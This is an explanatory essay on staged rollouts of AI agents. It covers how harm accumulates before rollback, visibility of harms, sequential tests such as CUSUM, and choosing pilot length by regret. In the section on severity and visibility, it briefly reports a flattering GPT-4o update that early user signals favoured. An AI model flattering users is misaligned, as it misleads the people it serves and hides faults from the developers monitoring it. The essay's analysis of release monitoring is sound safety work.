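# Harm Before Rollback: Detection Delay and Exposure Limits in Monitored AI Releases

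## What happens between a harmful release and its rollback

A staged rollout releases a new version of a software system to a growing share of its users or traffic, with a check before each increase. The developer monitors the new version while the share is small. If the version does damage, the developer returns users to the earlier one, which engineers call a rollback. Web and mobile companies have long worked this way, and recent proposals extend the practice to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. With this method, some users will encounter a fault before anyone notices it. How much harm they suffer depends on how many users are exposed, how often the fault occurs and how long the developer takes to find the fault and roll back the release.

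### Staged rollout in practice

*Balance Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov) reports that Apple's App Store offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for staged rollouts, while Google Play lets them choose their own. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a typical template from the ride-hailing company Uber, with five one-day stages in which 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users receive the new feature. Until the last day, a control group of equal size keeps the old version, so engineers can compare measures such as crash rates between the two groups over the same hours. Without a control group, they would have to compare different periods, and users behave differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

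Engineers at Google call the small first release a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that engineers try a version on live users because earlier testing misses some defects, however careful the developer is. Test environments never match the real service exactly, and tests do not cover every case.

For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends the same gradual release, with automatic rollback if information leaks or tool-use patterns become abnormal. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which focuses on embodied agents such as robots, adds a "shadow deployment" before activation, in which the new component processes the same live input as the old one but controls nothing. Once the component is active, monitoring leads to a decision to continue, restrict, escalate or roll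 back. The operator can also remove the component at once, return it to shadow status or confine it to lower-risk settings.

An exposure is one unit of use that could go wrong under the new version, such as a conversation or an agent task. The excess harm rate is the probability of harm per exposure under the new version minus that under the old one. The old rate is subtracted because returning users to the old version returns them to its faults too. Rollback means returning users to the earlier version, which stops new exposure but does not undo harm already done. Halting a rollout is a weaker step. Google explains in its app store help pages that a halt prevents more users from getting the new version, but those who already have it stay on it.

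### The parts of the detection window

The detection window is the time from the first harmful exposure to the end of exposure to the faulty version. *Know thy enemy*, Brown's guide for Google's cloud customers, divides an incident into the time until the problem reaches someone or something able to fix it and the time from then until the fix. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*, by Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues, divides an outbreak into more stages, from infection to symptoms, a visit to a clinic or pharmacy, the recording and transfer of data, an automated alert, an investigation and the first intervention. An AI release goes through much the same sequence, in which the effect appears, someone or something reports it, evidence accumulates, people decide to roll back, and engineers carry out the rollback.

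The surfacing delay is the time between a harmful action and the moment its effect can be noticed, like the incubation period of a disease. It depends on the kind of harm, and better monitoring does not shorten it. A user notices at once if an agent deletes an open document, but a wrong figure in a tax return may go unnoticed for months. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running a trial for at least as long as one unit of work takes. That minimum is too short for an agent whose mistakes can be noticed only after the task is finished.

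Many harms never reach the developer. Visibility is the probability that a harm reaches the monitor as a report or signal. It depends on whether the victim recognises the harm, knows whom to tell and bothers to do so, or on whether an automatic check covers that kind of failure. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Incidents of invalid model output were often detected by users. They attribute this partly to immaturity, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. These percentages do not measure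 visibility, because the database does not include harms that nobody reported.

Agents that customers build are harder for a developer to monitor. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company, which develops the Claude models, cannot reliably link such an agent's separate requests into one session, and it cannot tell whether a person at the customer's end checks the result.

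A single report is seldom enough to show that a release is harmful, so evidence has to accumulate. One Microsoft monitor raises an incident when more than 4% of calls fail within 60 minutes. A lower threshold or a shorter period would trigger the alert sooner but cause more false alarms, in which a new version is rolled back or paused although it is no worse than the old one. In the generative AI services, 11.0% of the incidents raised by monitors proved baseless, compared with 3.8% elsewhere, and Chen and colleagues note that engineers who investigate baseless incidents get to the real ones later. One way to choose the threshold is to use a sequential test, a statistical rule that remains valid when results are checked continuously.

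How engineers group the data matters as much as the threshold. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the service as a whole shows an error rate of only 1%, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors. Engineers can see the fault clearly if they plot the two versions separately. Google also warns against judging a half-hour trial by an hourly error count, because the count includes errors from before the trial began.

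The report must then reach the right people, who decide what to do. In the Microsoft data, 90.7% of incidents raised by monitors went to the correct team at the first attempt, while 14.3% of those reported by people had to be reassigned. Whoever receives the report must judge whether the release is to blame. Faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse can all cause strange model output, so its appearance shortly after a release is a reason to suspect the release but not proof. A developer can skip much of this deliberation by automating the rollback, if it is willing to withdraw some sound versions by mistake.

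A rollback is faster if the old version is still ready to run and people have practised the switch. In an illustrative table of risks, Brown rates a bad release that takes down the whole service, with an untested rollback, as "common" and "catastrophic". At Microsoft, engineers resolved 15.2% of the severe generative AI incidents by rollback. Across incidents in general, mitigation took an average of 1.12 time units in generative AI services and 0.65 in others, but the company does not disclose the length of a unit. The rollback share and mitigation times apply only loosely to harmful model behaviour, because the main symptom in the severe cases was usually a slow service or a failed deployment, and only 14.5% concerned invalid output.

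### What a rollback leaves behind

Tasks may still be running when the developer switches versions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn (one uninterrupted stretch of work) lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. If the developer redirects only new tasks, the faulty version keeps running and the detection window stays open until the last old task ends. Stopping all the old tasks closes the window sooner but can leave work half done, such as a database with only some of its records moved.

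A rollback cannot undo other effects. From a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, Anthropic estimates that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most of these presumably did no harm, and privacy rules prevented the company's staff from checking Claude's classification of the calls by hand. The figure still gives a rough idea of how much ordinary agent work a rollback could not undo. Even reversible actions may not be reversed, because someone must first discover that they need to be. A fault can also continue to cause problems after the rollback through the data it produced. For example, an agent on the old version may read a file that the new version corrupted and build on it.

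### The expected loss

The basic formula for the loss from a faulty release is

expected loss = excess harm rate × loss per harm × exposures during the window

Li and colleagues define the cost of a phased release as the sum, over every unit that received the new version, of its outcome under the new version minus its outcome under the old. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so the developer uses the control group to estimate the difference. If each exposure raises the probability of a harm by the same amount *d*, and each harm adds *L* to the cost, the expected cost is *dL* for one exposure and *dLN* for *N* exposures. When the number of exposures is uncertain because the alarm may come early or late, the formula uses the expected number in place of *N*.

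The count of tasks has to begin at the release, even though the detection window opens only at the first harmful exposure. The tasks that went well before that exposure carried the same risk as the later ones, so leaving them out makes the estimate of expected loss too low.

In the formula, time affects the expected loss only through the number of exposures. A fault that lasts ten days at 1,000 tasks a day has the same expected loss as one that lasts an hour at 10,000 tasks an hour, because both have 10,000 chances to do harm. Brown's formula for the yearly loss from a risk multiplies the time to detect and repair a failure by its frequency and the share of users affected. With steady traffic, time multiplied by share is proportional to the number of exposures, so time plays the same role in both formulas. Brown recommends aiming for estimates within an order of magnitude and warns readers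 not to take the results as precise.

The formula gives an average, which is a poor guide when one harm can be far larger than all the others. Google notes a similar limit in its own model of canary releases, which covers failed requests but not the consequences of an incident such as a data leak.

### A running example

Suppose a developer releases a new version of an agent that causes one harm per 10,000 tasks. The old version never causes this harm, so the excess harm rate is also one in 10,000. Visibility is one half, meaning that on average half of the harms reach the monitor, so it receives one report per 20,000 tasks. The alarm goes off at the third report. The numbers are invented, and the example is easier than real monitoring in one respect, because every report is genuine.

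The table applies Uber's five-day schedule to this agent, in a service that handles 200,000 tasks a day. It shows what to expect if nobody intervenes, assuming that harms surface and reports arrive immediately.

| Day | Share of tasks on the new version | Tasks | Expected harms | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 5% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20% | 40,000 | 4 | 2 |
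| 4 | 50% | 100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 200,000 | 20 | 10 |

At this stage, a first day without reports is very weak evidence that the version is safe. With 0.1 reports expected, the monitor receives none about nine times in ten, even though the version is faulty. But delay also adds little expected harm at this stage. If people need six hours to decide on and carry out the rollback, another 500 tasks run on the faulty version, with 0.05 expected harms. At full release, the same six hours would add 50,000 tasks and five expected harms.

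### Why a small release is not simply safer

Starting with a small share of traffic reduces the expected harm during delays that last equally long at any traffic level: the surfacing delay, the decision and the rollback itself. It doesn't reduce the harm expected while evidence accumulates. Google calculates that a 5% trial does a twentieth of the damage of a full release if detection and rollback take equally long in both. That assumption is reasonable for a version that fails on every fifth request, because even a small trial shows the fault within moments. For the agent in the example, however, three reports take twenty times as long to arrive at 5% of the traffic as at full release. The number of tasks needed to produce them is the same on average, so the smaller share only spreads the same expected harm over more days.

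Caution also delays the benefits of a new version when it is good, as most are. In the example, a developer who stays at 1% waits ten days on average for a single report from a faulty version. If the version is sound, 99% of tasks go without the improvement during that wait. Li and colleagues point out that these losses add up quickly at companies that release thousands of features a year, and a team that ships a new version every day cannot give each one its own week-long trial. Regret, the loss from a decision compared with the best decision had the truth been known, measures the harm from releasing a faulty version and the benefit lost by delaying a good one on the same scale. An exposure cap, a fixed limit on how many exposures may occur before a further decision, restricts the harm directly, whether or not any report arrives.

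## How much harm occurs before a monitor raises the alarm

In the running example, the faulty agent causes about six harms before the alarm goes off, whether the developer releases it in an hour or over a week. The calculation assumes that people can notice each harm at once and that the old version never causes that kind of harm. If the old version does cause it, the monitor can raise false alarms, and the amount of harm before the alarm depends on how rare the developer wants false alarms to be.

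### Counting harms instead of days

If each harm reaches the monitor with probability *q*, the monitor receives one report per 1/*q* harms on average. For an alarm that needs *k* reports, this gives

average number of harms before the alarm = *k*/*q*

If the alarm requires three reports and visibility is one half, six harms occur on average before the monitor raises it. At one harm per 10,000 tasks, that takes an average of 60,000 tasks. A service that runs 10,000 tasks a day on the new version reaches 60,000 tasks in six days, and one that runs a million a day reaches that number in under two hours. On the five-day schedule in the table above, the 60,000th task comes about two hours into the fourth day.

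*k*/*q* depends on neither traffic nor the harm rate. A faster rollout brings the harms and the reports forward in the same proportion. A fault that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tasks to find, but it causes the same number of harms before it is found. The result holds only if exposure ends at the last report, so any harm during the surfacing delay or the rollback is additional.

The number of harms that occur by the time the alarm goes off varies widely around its average of six. In one case in eight, the first three harms are all reported and the alarm goes off at the third. In about one case in eleven, at least ten harms occur. A developer who acts on the first report instead of the third cuts the average to two, but no rule that waits for reports of harm can prevent the first one. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (2015)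 covers a medical rule similar to the *k*-report alarm, in which a signal requires a minimum number of events.

### Ordinary harms and repeated looks

Suppose the old version also causes this harm once per 10,000 tasks, and the new version is no worse. The three-report alarm still goes off after 60,000 tasks on average. A rule that only counts reports will eventually withdraw every version, so the monitor has to compare the number of reports with the number expected if the new version were no worse than the old one.

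An ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms when a developer checks it repeatedly. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good, and the developer acts when the value falls below 5%. The 5% error rate holds only for a single look at a sample whose size the developer fixed in advance. If the developer watches a dashboard and stops at the first alarming value, every look gives a chance fluctuation another opportunity to cross the line. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, calculate that such peeking can more than double the false-positive rate by 10,000 observations. With unlimited looks, the rate reaches 100%. They also show a commercial dashboard on which a version compared with itself crossed the 95% line.

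*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) argues that canary releases need sequential tests because waiting for the planned sample size, though statistically sound, would expose users to harm in the meantime.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the basic method in the 1940s. It compares two hypotheses: either the version is sound, or it multiplies the rate of harm by a known factor *r*. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* sets out the version for counts of adverse events. If the monitor expected λ ordinary reports by now and has received *x*, the data are

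*r*^*x* × e^(−(*r* − 1)λ)

times as probable under a faulty version as under a sound one. This number is the likelihood ratio. Its logarithm is easier to follow, because it rises by ln *r* with every report and falls steadily by *r* − 1 for every ordinary report that the monitor expects.

The developer withdraws the version if the ratio reaches an upper limit and accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower one. Limits of 20 and 1/20 keep the chances of wrongly withdrawing and wrongly accepting a version each below 5%. When testing for a doubling, seven reports against an expected two give a ratio of 17, so testing continues. An eighth report raises the ratio to 35, and the developer rolls back. If three reports were expected and none arrived, the ratio is just under 1/20, low enough to rule out a doubling at this standard.

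Checking the ratio repeatedly does not push the chance of a false alarm above its limit. If the version is sound, the ratio behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and accepts only fair bets. His expected wealth stays at one dollar, so he has at most one chance in 20 of ever reaching 20 dollars. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) recounts Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that, when observations are independent and identically distributed, no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average, under either hypothesis.

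A developer seldom knows *r* in advance, so the mixture version of the test calculates the likelihood ratio for many possible fault sizes and takes a weighted average. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the developer can stop when the average reaches 20 and keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Given enough data, the mixture test will detect any real difference, but it has no lower threshold at which it declares a version sound.

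The choice of weights has a fairly small effect on how long a test runs. In simulations by Johari and colleagues, a tenfold error in the assumed spread of effects lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and a thousandfold error doubled it. The three researchers had ties to Optimizely, which sells software for online experiments, and a commercial platform adopted their method in 2015. Uber also uses a mixture test for its rollouts, and Netflix runs continuously valid tests on its canary releases, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022).

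Vaccine monitoring often uses a test similar to the mixture test. At each look, analysts use the rate increase that best fits the data instead of averaging over many. This makes an alarm more likely, so they calculate a stricter limit beforehand from the planned number of looks, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 vaccine studies, found that 61.1% used some form of probability ratio test and 55.6% examined the data weekly.

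### Page's CUSUM and Lorden's bound

Wald's test assumes that a fault is either present from the first task or never occurs. Some faults begin later, for instance when a rollout reaches a new group of users or someone changes a tool the agent relies on. After a long fault-free period, the log-likelihood ratio is far below zero, so many harms would have to occur before it climbed back.

E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954 called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The score starts at zero and rises and falls as in Wald's test, except that any report that would take it below zero leaves it at zero. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a fixed threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that this works because reports lower the score on average before the fault begins and raise it afterwards. The paper contrasts CUSUM with Walter Shewhart's older control charts,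 which use only the latest measurement and can be very slow to detect a small change. The Microsoft monitor that counts failures over 60 minutes resembles those charts because it ignores anything that happened before that window.

A CUSUM has no end, so chance will eventually trigger it even if the version is sound. Statisticians therefore describe its false alarms by the average number of observations between them, here called γ. In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how short the detection delay could be for a given γ. He measured the delay in the worst case, over all times at which the fault might begin and all data that might have come before. For large γ, the shortest possible delay is about

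ln γ / *I*

where *I* is the average amount by which one observation raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio once the fault is present. Lorden showed that Page's rule reaches this bound to a first approximation, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion.

Veeravalli and Banerjee show that detection takes longest when a fault begins while the score is at zero, because the score must then climb the full distance to the alarm threshold. A release that is faulty from its first task starts with the score at zero, so Lorden's bound fits it well.

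### The approximation for rare harms

Lorden's result gives the detection delay as a number of observations. If each observation is the gap between one harm and the next, measured in tasks rather than hours, the delay is also a number of harms. This assumes, for now, that the monitor learns of every harm.

If harms are rare and independent, the gaps follow an exponential distribution. With a unit chosen so that the average gap is 1 under the old version, it is 1/*r* under the faulty one. A gap of length *x* changes the score by ln *r* − (*r* − 1)*x*. Under the faulty version the average change per harm is therefore

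*I* = ln *r* − (*r* − 1)/*r*

Let *A* be the average number of ordinary harms between false alarms. By Lorden's result, about ln *A* / *I* harms occur before the alarm. Out of every *r* harms, one would have happened anyway and *r* − 1 are due to the fault. Multiplying by (*r* − 1)/*r* gives

excess harms before the alarm ≈ (*r* − 1) ln *A* / (*r* ln *r* − *r* + 1)

The result again does not depend on the speed of the rollout. El Karoui, Loisel and Salhi (2017), in *Minimax optimality in robust detection of a disorder time*, also measured both the detection delay and the distance between false alarms in numbers of events. They proved that CUSUM minimizes the worst-case expected number of events before detection, for events whose underlying rate may vary in a known way.

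The table uses *A* = 1,000 and an ordinary rate of one harm per 10,000 tasks. At 200,000 tasks a day, a sound version would then trigger a false alarm about every 50 days.

| Factor by which the harm rate rises | Harms before the alarm | Excess harms | Tasks before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 96 | 32 | 638,000 |
| 2 | 36 | 18 | 179,000 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 17,000 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4,900 |

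A fault that doubles the harm rate causes about 18 excess harms before the alarm, while one that raises it tenfold causes about 4. The milder fault does more damage because it takes much longer to detect. A tenfold rate produces about five harms in 5,000 tasks where half a harm is expected, which is hard to attribute to chance. At the doubled rate, each harm is weaker evidence of a fault. The score must reach about 6.9 in both cases, and each harm raises it by only 0.19 on average at the doubled rate, compared with 1.4 at the tenfold rate. A smaller share of the harms is excess at the doubled rate, but the longer wait outweighs this.

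If only some harms produce reports, *A* and the result both count reports. Dividing the result by visibility, the fraction of harms that are reported, gives the number of harms. At a visibility of one half, about 36 excess harms occur before the alarm if the harm rate doubles, and about 9 if it rises tenfold.

### The price of fewer false alarms

Making false alarms rarer delays detection, and the formula shows how many harms this adds. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *A*, each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds the same number of harms, about six for a fault that doubles the rate and 1.5 for one that multiplies it by ten. A developer whose staff have begun to ignore alarms can therefore make false alarms much rarer with only a moderate increase in harm, although users suffer that harm while the developer benefits from fewer interruptions.

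The same arithmetic applies when a developer monitors many kinds of harm at once. A hundred independent monitors produce a hundred times as many false alarms as one. To bring the total back down, the developer has to make *A* a hundred times as large for each monitor, and about 12 more excess harms then occur before a monitor detects a doubled rate.

### How far to trust the approximation

Lorden's bound is a first-order result, meaning that the ratio of the delay it gives to the true delay approaches one as false alarms become extremely rare. The two delays can still differ by a few observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a similar large-threshold approximation with simulations of a related detection rule. When the probability of a false alarm was about 12%, the approximation gave a delay of 10.3 observations and the simulation gave 6.9. When the probability was about six in a million,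 the approximation gave 30.2 and the simulation gave 27.6.

The formula can give impossible results for mild faults. If the harm rate rises by 10%, it predicts about 1,570 harms before the alarm, 143 of them excess. But even a version with no fault triggers the alarm after 1,000 harms on average, and a higher harm rate can only make the alarm come sooner. At most 91 of those 1,000 harms could be excess.

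A more accurate calculation accounts for the score returning to zero and for how far the last harm pushes it past the threshold. It gives roughly 25 excess harms for the 10% rise, 12 for the doubled rate and 4 for the tenfold rate. Milder faults still do more damage, but the differences are smaller than in the table. This pattern doesn't extend to very mild faults, because a 1% rise adds at most about ten excess harms for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Faults do the most damage when they are small enough to look like chance but large enough for the excess harms to add up.

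The calculations also assume that the developer tuned the score to the right *r*. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (Laub, El Karoui and colleagues, 2020) gives a form of the CUSUM in which the score rises by 1 with each event and falls by (*r* − 1)/ln *r* for each event expected under normal conditions. For a monitor tuned to a tenfold rise, the fall is 3.9. If the true rate has only doubled, the score gains 2 on average and loses 3.9 in the time one event would normally be expected, so it tends to fall and only a chance cluster of events can set off the alarm. A monitor tuned to a doubling does detect a tenfold rise, but by the first-order formula about 10 excess harms occur first, compared with 4 for a monitor tuned to the tenfold rise.

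*CGR-CUSUM* (2022) warns of such delays in hospital monitoring, where the size of an increase is rarely known beforehand, and estimates the size from the data. Lorden showed that a rule that estimates the size as data arrive can match his bound to first order over a range of sizes. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) instead designs the monitor for the least favourable case. Small changes remain hard to detect with either approach. In simulations of a patient registry over five years, *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (2024) found that charts set to allow a 5% chance of a false signal had only moderate power to detect small shifts.

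### Clusters and drifting rates

The rule of *k*/*q* harms holds if harms occur one at a time and each has the same chance of producing a report, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The harms need not be independent of one another. The sequential tests also assume that each report is separate evidence. If one customer runs the same faulty task 20 times, the 20 reports may reflect a single unusual file, and a monitor that counts them separately will raise false alarms. To avoid this, the developer can require reports from three different customers. But if every affected customer suffers 20 harms at once, about 60 harms will occur before the alarm.

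Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this kind of dependence is normal for deployed language models, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers and tools feed their output back into later steps. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on a week of Uber data, which they divided at random into two groups with no real difference between them. When the data were checked hourly, a sequential test that treated all observations as independent exceeded its 5% limit on false positives. Three methods that accounted for repeated observations of the same user brought the rate back below 5%, with similar power to detect a real change.

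*Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes conditions under which CUSUM remains optimal to first order for dependent data. But the developer has to model how each observation depends on the earlier ones, and each harm may provide much less evidence than the simple formula assumes.

The ordinary rate may also change. In the French call centre that Laub and colleagues studied, whether a day was a weekday or a Saturday explained nearly 97% of the variation in daily calls. A monitor can allow for a known pattern like this, but an unexpected shift may look like a fault or hide one. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes this problem in the US Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors medical records for side effects. When its developers tested the system on two whooping cough vaccines, the older vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than the newer one, although earlier studies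 had led them to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because data collection had improved.

A control group protects against shifts in the rate of reports over time. If the two groups handle equal traffic and the new version is no more harmful than the old one, each report is equally likely to come from either group, at any hour or day. If the new version doubles the rate of reports, two thirds of them come from its users. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* develops a sequential test of this kind for software errors whose rate changes over time.

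With this protection, more harm occurs before the alarm, because chance now affects both counts. With full visibility and one false alarm per 1,000 reports from the two groups together, Lorden's formula gives about 41 excess harms for a doubled rate, compared with 18 when the developer knows the ordinary rate exactly. A larger control group reduces the difference, and one is available early in a rollout, when most traffic is still on the old version.

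### Severity and visibility

All these results count harms equally, whatever their severity. If severity doesn't affect whether a harm is reported, the expected loss is still the expected number of harms times the average loss. But if one harm in 100 is a disaster, the six harms in the running example carry about a 6% chance of at least one disaster. Most rollouts will therefore end without one, and the developer will see no sign of the risk. If even one disaster is unacceptable, an alarm triggered by harm comes too late, and the developer has to look for warning signs such as near misses or limit exposure beforehand.

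Medical records only partly support the idea that severe harms are more likely to be reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions to drugs. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. For adverse drug reactions in general, *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in 12 countries that found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

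At these visibilities, about 4 harms would occur before an AI developer received three reports at the Australian rate, 50 at the median rate and 75 at the Canadian rate. Nobody knows whether harms from AI agents would be reported at similar rates. The developer also could not infer visibility from the alarm, because it would receive the same three reports whether 4 harms had occurred or 75.

A change in how visible harms are between versions can mislead the monitor even more. The tests compare rates of reports, so they detect a higher harm rate only if users report about the same share of harms as before. If a new version causes twice as many harms, but its mistakes are so convincing that users notice and report half as large a share of them, the number of reports stays the same, and no sequential test will find the fault from those reports, however long it runs. User signals can even favour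 a worse version, as in 2025, when early user measures favoured a flattering update of OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Conversely, a new "report a problem" button can make a sound version look dangerous.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) evaluates monitors that follow a mathematical solution or a conversation step by step. It measures detection delay as the average share of steps completed before a correct alarm. This average excludes unsafe cases that the monitor never flagged, which the paper accounts for in a separate measure of power. A monitor could therefore have a very short average delay and still miss most of the harm.

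As visibility approaches zero, *k*/*q* grows without limit. At a visibility of one in 1,000, the alarm in the running example goes off after an average of 3,000 harms and 30 million tasks, which takes 150 days at full release. The developer can reduce this number by reviewing a random 1% of tasks itself. If the reviewers can recognise the harm, visibility is at least about 1%, and the average falls to 300 harms or fewer. If neither users nor reviewers can recognise the harm, visibility is zero and the alarm never goes off.

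## Setting rollout speed by regret and expected loss

A developer that never releases a new version causes none of the harm counted so far, but its users never get the improvements. Choosing a rollout speed therefore means weighing harm against delay. Statisticians have studied this tradeoff since the 1960s, first for medical trials and later for tests of websites and advertisements.

### Three kinds of loss

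A rollout can cause three kinds of loss. A bad release harms users until the developer withdraws it. A slow rollout of a good version withholds its benefit from users still on the old one. A false alarm takes staff time and withholds the benefit for longer, or permanently if nobody tries the version again.

*Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026), a paper on what companies do after an experiment, makes a similar division. Its measure of regret consists of the losses from releasing a treatment that does not work and from withholding one that does, plus a further loss when the company releases the right treatment but bases later decisions on a wrong estimate of its effect.

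Withheld benefit is easy to overlook because nobody files a report about it. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) makes this point about medicine, where the harm from delayed treatment may become visible only when researchers follow decisions over time.

Ordinary significance tests give little weight to the benefit lost by holding back something useful. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects that medical trials conventionally allow a 5% chance of adopting a useless treatment and a 10–20% chance of rejecting a useful one, however much each error would harm patients. In an early trial of a drug combination for severe COVID-19, 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care. The investigators concluded that the drugs brought no benefit, because the difference was not statistically significant. Manski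 replies that a doctor could reasonably have read the same results as weak evidence for the drugs, at a time when no good standard treatment existed.

### Expected loss, regret and minimax regret

To calculate an expected loss, the developer needs a value for each harm and benefit, and a prior, which is a probability for each way the new version might turn out. It then works out the average loss for every possible rollout plan and picks the plan with the lowest.

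With two options, regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong one times the loss from that error, as Manski explains. Cumulative regret adds this up over a series of decisions. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) defines it over *T* steps as *T* times the better option's average reward, minus the strategy's expected total reward. Nobody can calculate the regret of a rollout while the truth is unknown, so researchers calculate it for each possible truth to see how fast a rule's losses grow with the number of users. This requires no prior, but it does not produce a single best plan, because the best plan may depend on the size of the fault.

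To apply minimax regret, the developer finds the greatest regret each plan could produce under any of the possible truths, then chooses the plan for which this maximum is smallest. The developer has to list the possible truths and value the outcomes, but does not have to say how likely each truth is. Manski contrasts this with the maximin rule, which ranks plans only by their worst possible outcome and which he calls ultra-conservative. Under maximin, a developer that thinks a new version might be worse than the old one would never release it, because keeping the old version is the only plan that cannot make matters worse.

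Minimax regret can fail to determine how large a test should be when the range of possible truths is too broad. *How Much to Experiment?* (Kawato and Sakaguchi, 2026) studies a test in which half of *m* people receive each of two treatments and everyone else then receives the one that did better. If the difference between the treatments could be any size, the maximum regret is infinite for every *m*. If the difference has a limit but the random variation does not, the maximum regret is the same for every *m*. When both have limits, the best test size depends on those limits. For a population of 500 in the paper's example, the best test has 100 people if the difference is at most 1, and 24 if it may be as large as 10.

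Minimising expected loss and minimising expected regret lead to the same plan. Regret is the developer's loss minus the loss under the best possible decision, and the latter does not depend on what the developer does. The example below uses expected regret because it is zero when the developer makes no mistake.

### How long a pilot should run

Suppose a developer tries a new version on *m* tasks, which make up a share *f* of the traffic, while the old version handles the rest. If a report of harm arrives, the developer rolls back. If no report has arrived by the end of the pilot, everyone gets the new version for the rest of its life. As before, people can notice each harm at once and every report is genuine. With a probability of π that the version is bad, the expected regret is

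(1 − π) × *b* × *m*(1 − *f*)/*f* + π × ℓ × [*m* + (*N* − *m*/*f*) × e^(−*pqm*)]

Here *b* is the new version's benefit per task, and *N* is the number of tasks over its whole life, including the pilot. A bad version causes harm with probability *p* on each task, and *q* is visibility. If each harm causes a loss of *L*, the net loss per task is ℓ = *pL* − *b*, because even a bad version provides the benefit *b*.

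The term before the plus sign is the benefit withheld if the new version is good. When the pilot has handled *m* tasks, the whole service has handled *m*/*f*, and *m*(1 − *f*)/*f* of them went to the old version.

The rest is the loss if the version is bad. The *m* in the square brackets is the number of tasks in the pilot. The pilot produces no report with probability e^(−*pqm*), and in that case the bad version handles all the remaining *N* − *m*/*f* tasks.

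This example uses the running example's harm rate of one per 10,000 tasks and its visibility of one half. We also assume that the version has a 5% probability of being bad, that the benefit is 5 cents per task, and that the pilot takes 1% of one billion total tasks. If a harm costs $1,500, a bad version does an average of 15 cents of harm per task, so its net loss is 10 cents per task.

| Pilot tasks | Chance that a bad version passes | Expected benefit withheld | Expected loss from a bad version | Total |
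|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| 20,000 | 37% | $94,000 | $1,836,000 | $1,930,000 |
| 79,000 | 1.9% | $371,000 | $96,000 | $467,000 |
| 200,000 | 0.005% | $940,000 | $1,200 | $942,000 |

The best pilot has about 79,000 tasks. If the billion tasks are spread evenly over a year, the pilot lasts about three days. Never releasing the version would have an expected regret of $47.5 million, because 95% of such versions are good.

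Making the pilot too long is safer than making it too short. Expected regret is about $573,000 for a pilot 40,000 tasks longer than the best one, and about $892,000 for a pilot 40,000 tasks shorter.

If each harm costs $15,000 instead of $1,500, the net loss per task rises from 10 cents to $1.45, but the best pilot grows only to about 132,000 tasks. The reason is that each additional 20,000 tasks reduce the chance of missing the fault by 63%, so a moderately longer pilot offsets a large increase in the stakes. A good approximation to the best size is

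*m* ≈ (1/*pq*) × ln[π ℓ *N* *pq* *f* / ((1 − π) *b* (1 − *f*))]

The net loss, the number of tasks over the version's life and the benefit all appear inside the logarithm. Multiplying the net loss by 14.5 adds 20,000 × ln 14.5, or about 53,000 tasks, to the pilot. Doubling the number of tasks over the version's life adds about 14,000. The harm rate and visibility also appear outside the logarithm, so they affect the pilot's length much more. A fault that is ten times harder to see needs a pilot several times as long.

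The minimax-regret criterion gives a longer pilot here, about 105,000 tasks. At that size, regret is about $521,000 whether the version is good or bad. The developer no longer uses its belief that 5% of versions are bad, and acts as if it believed about 16% were.

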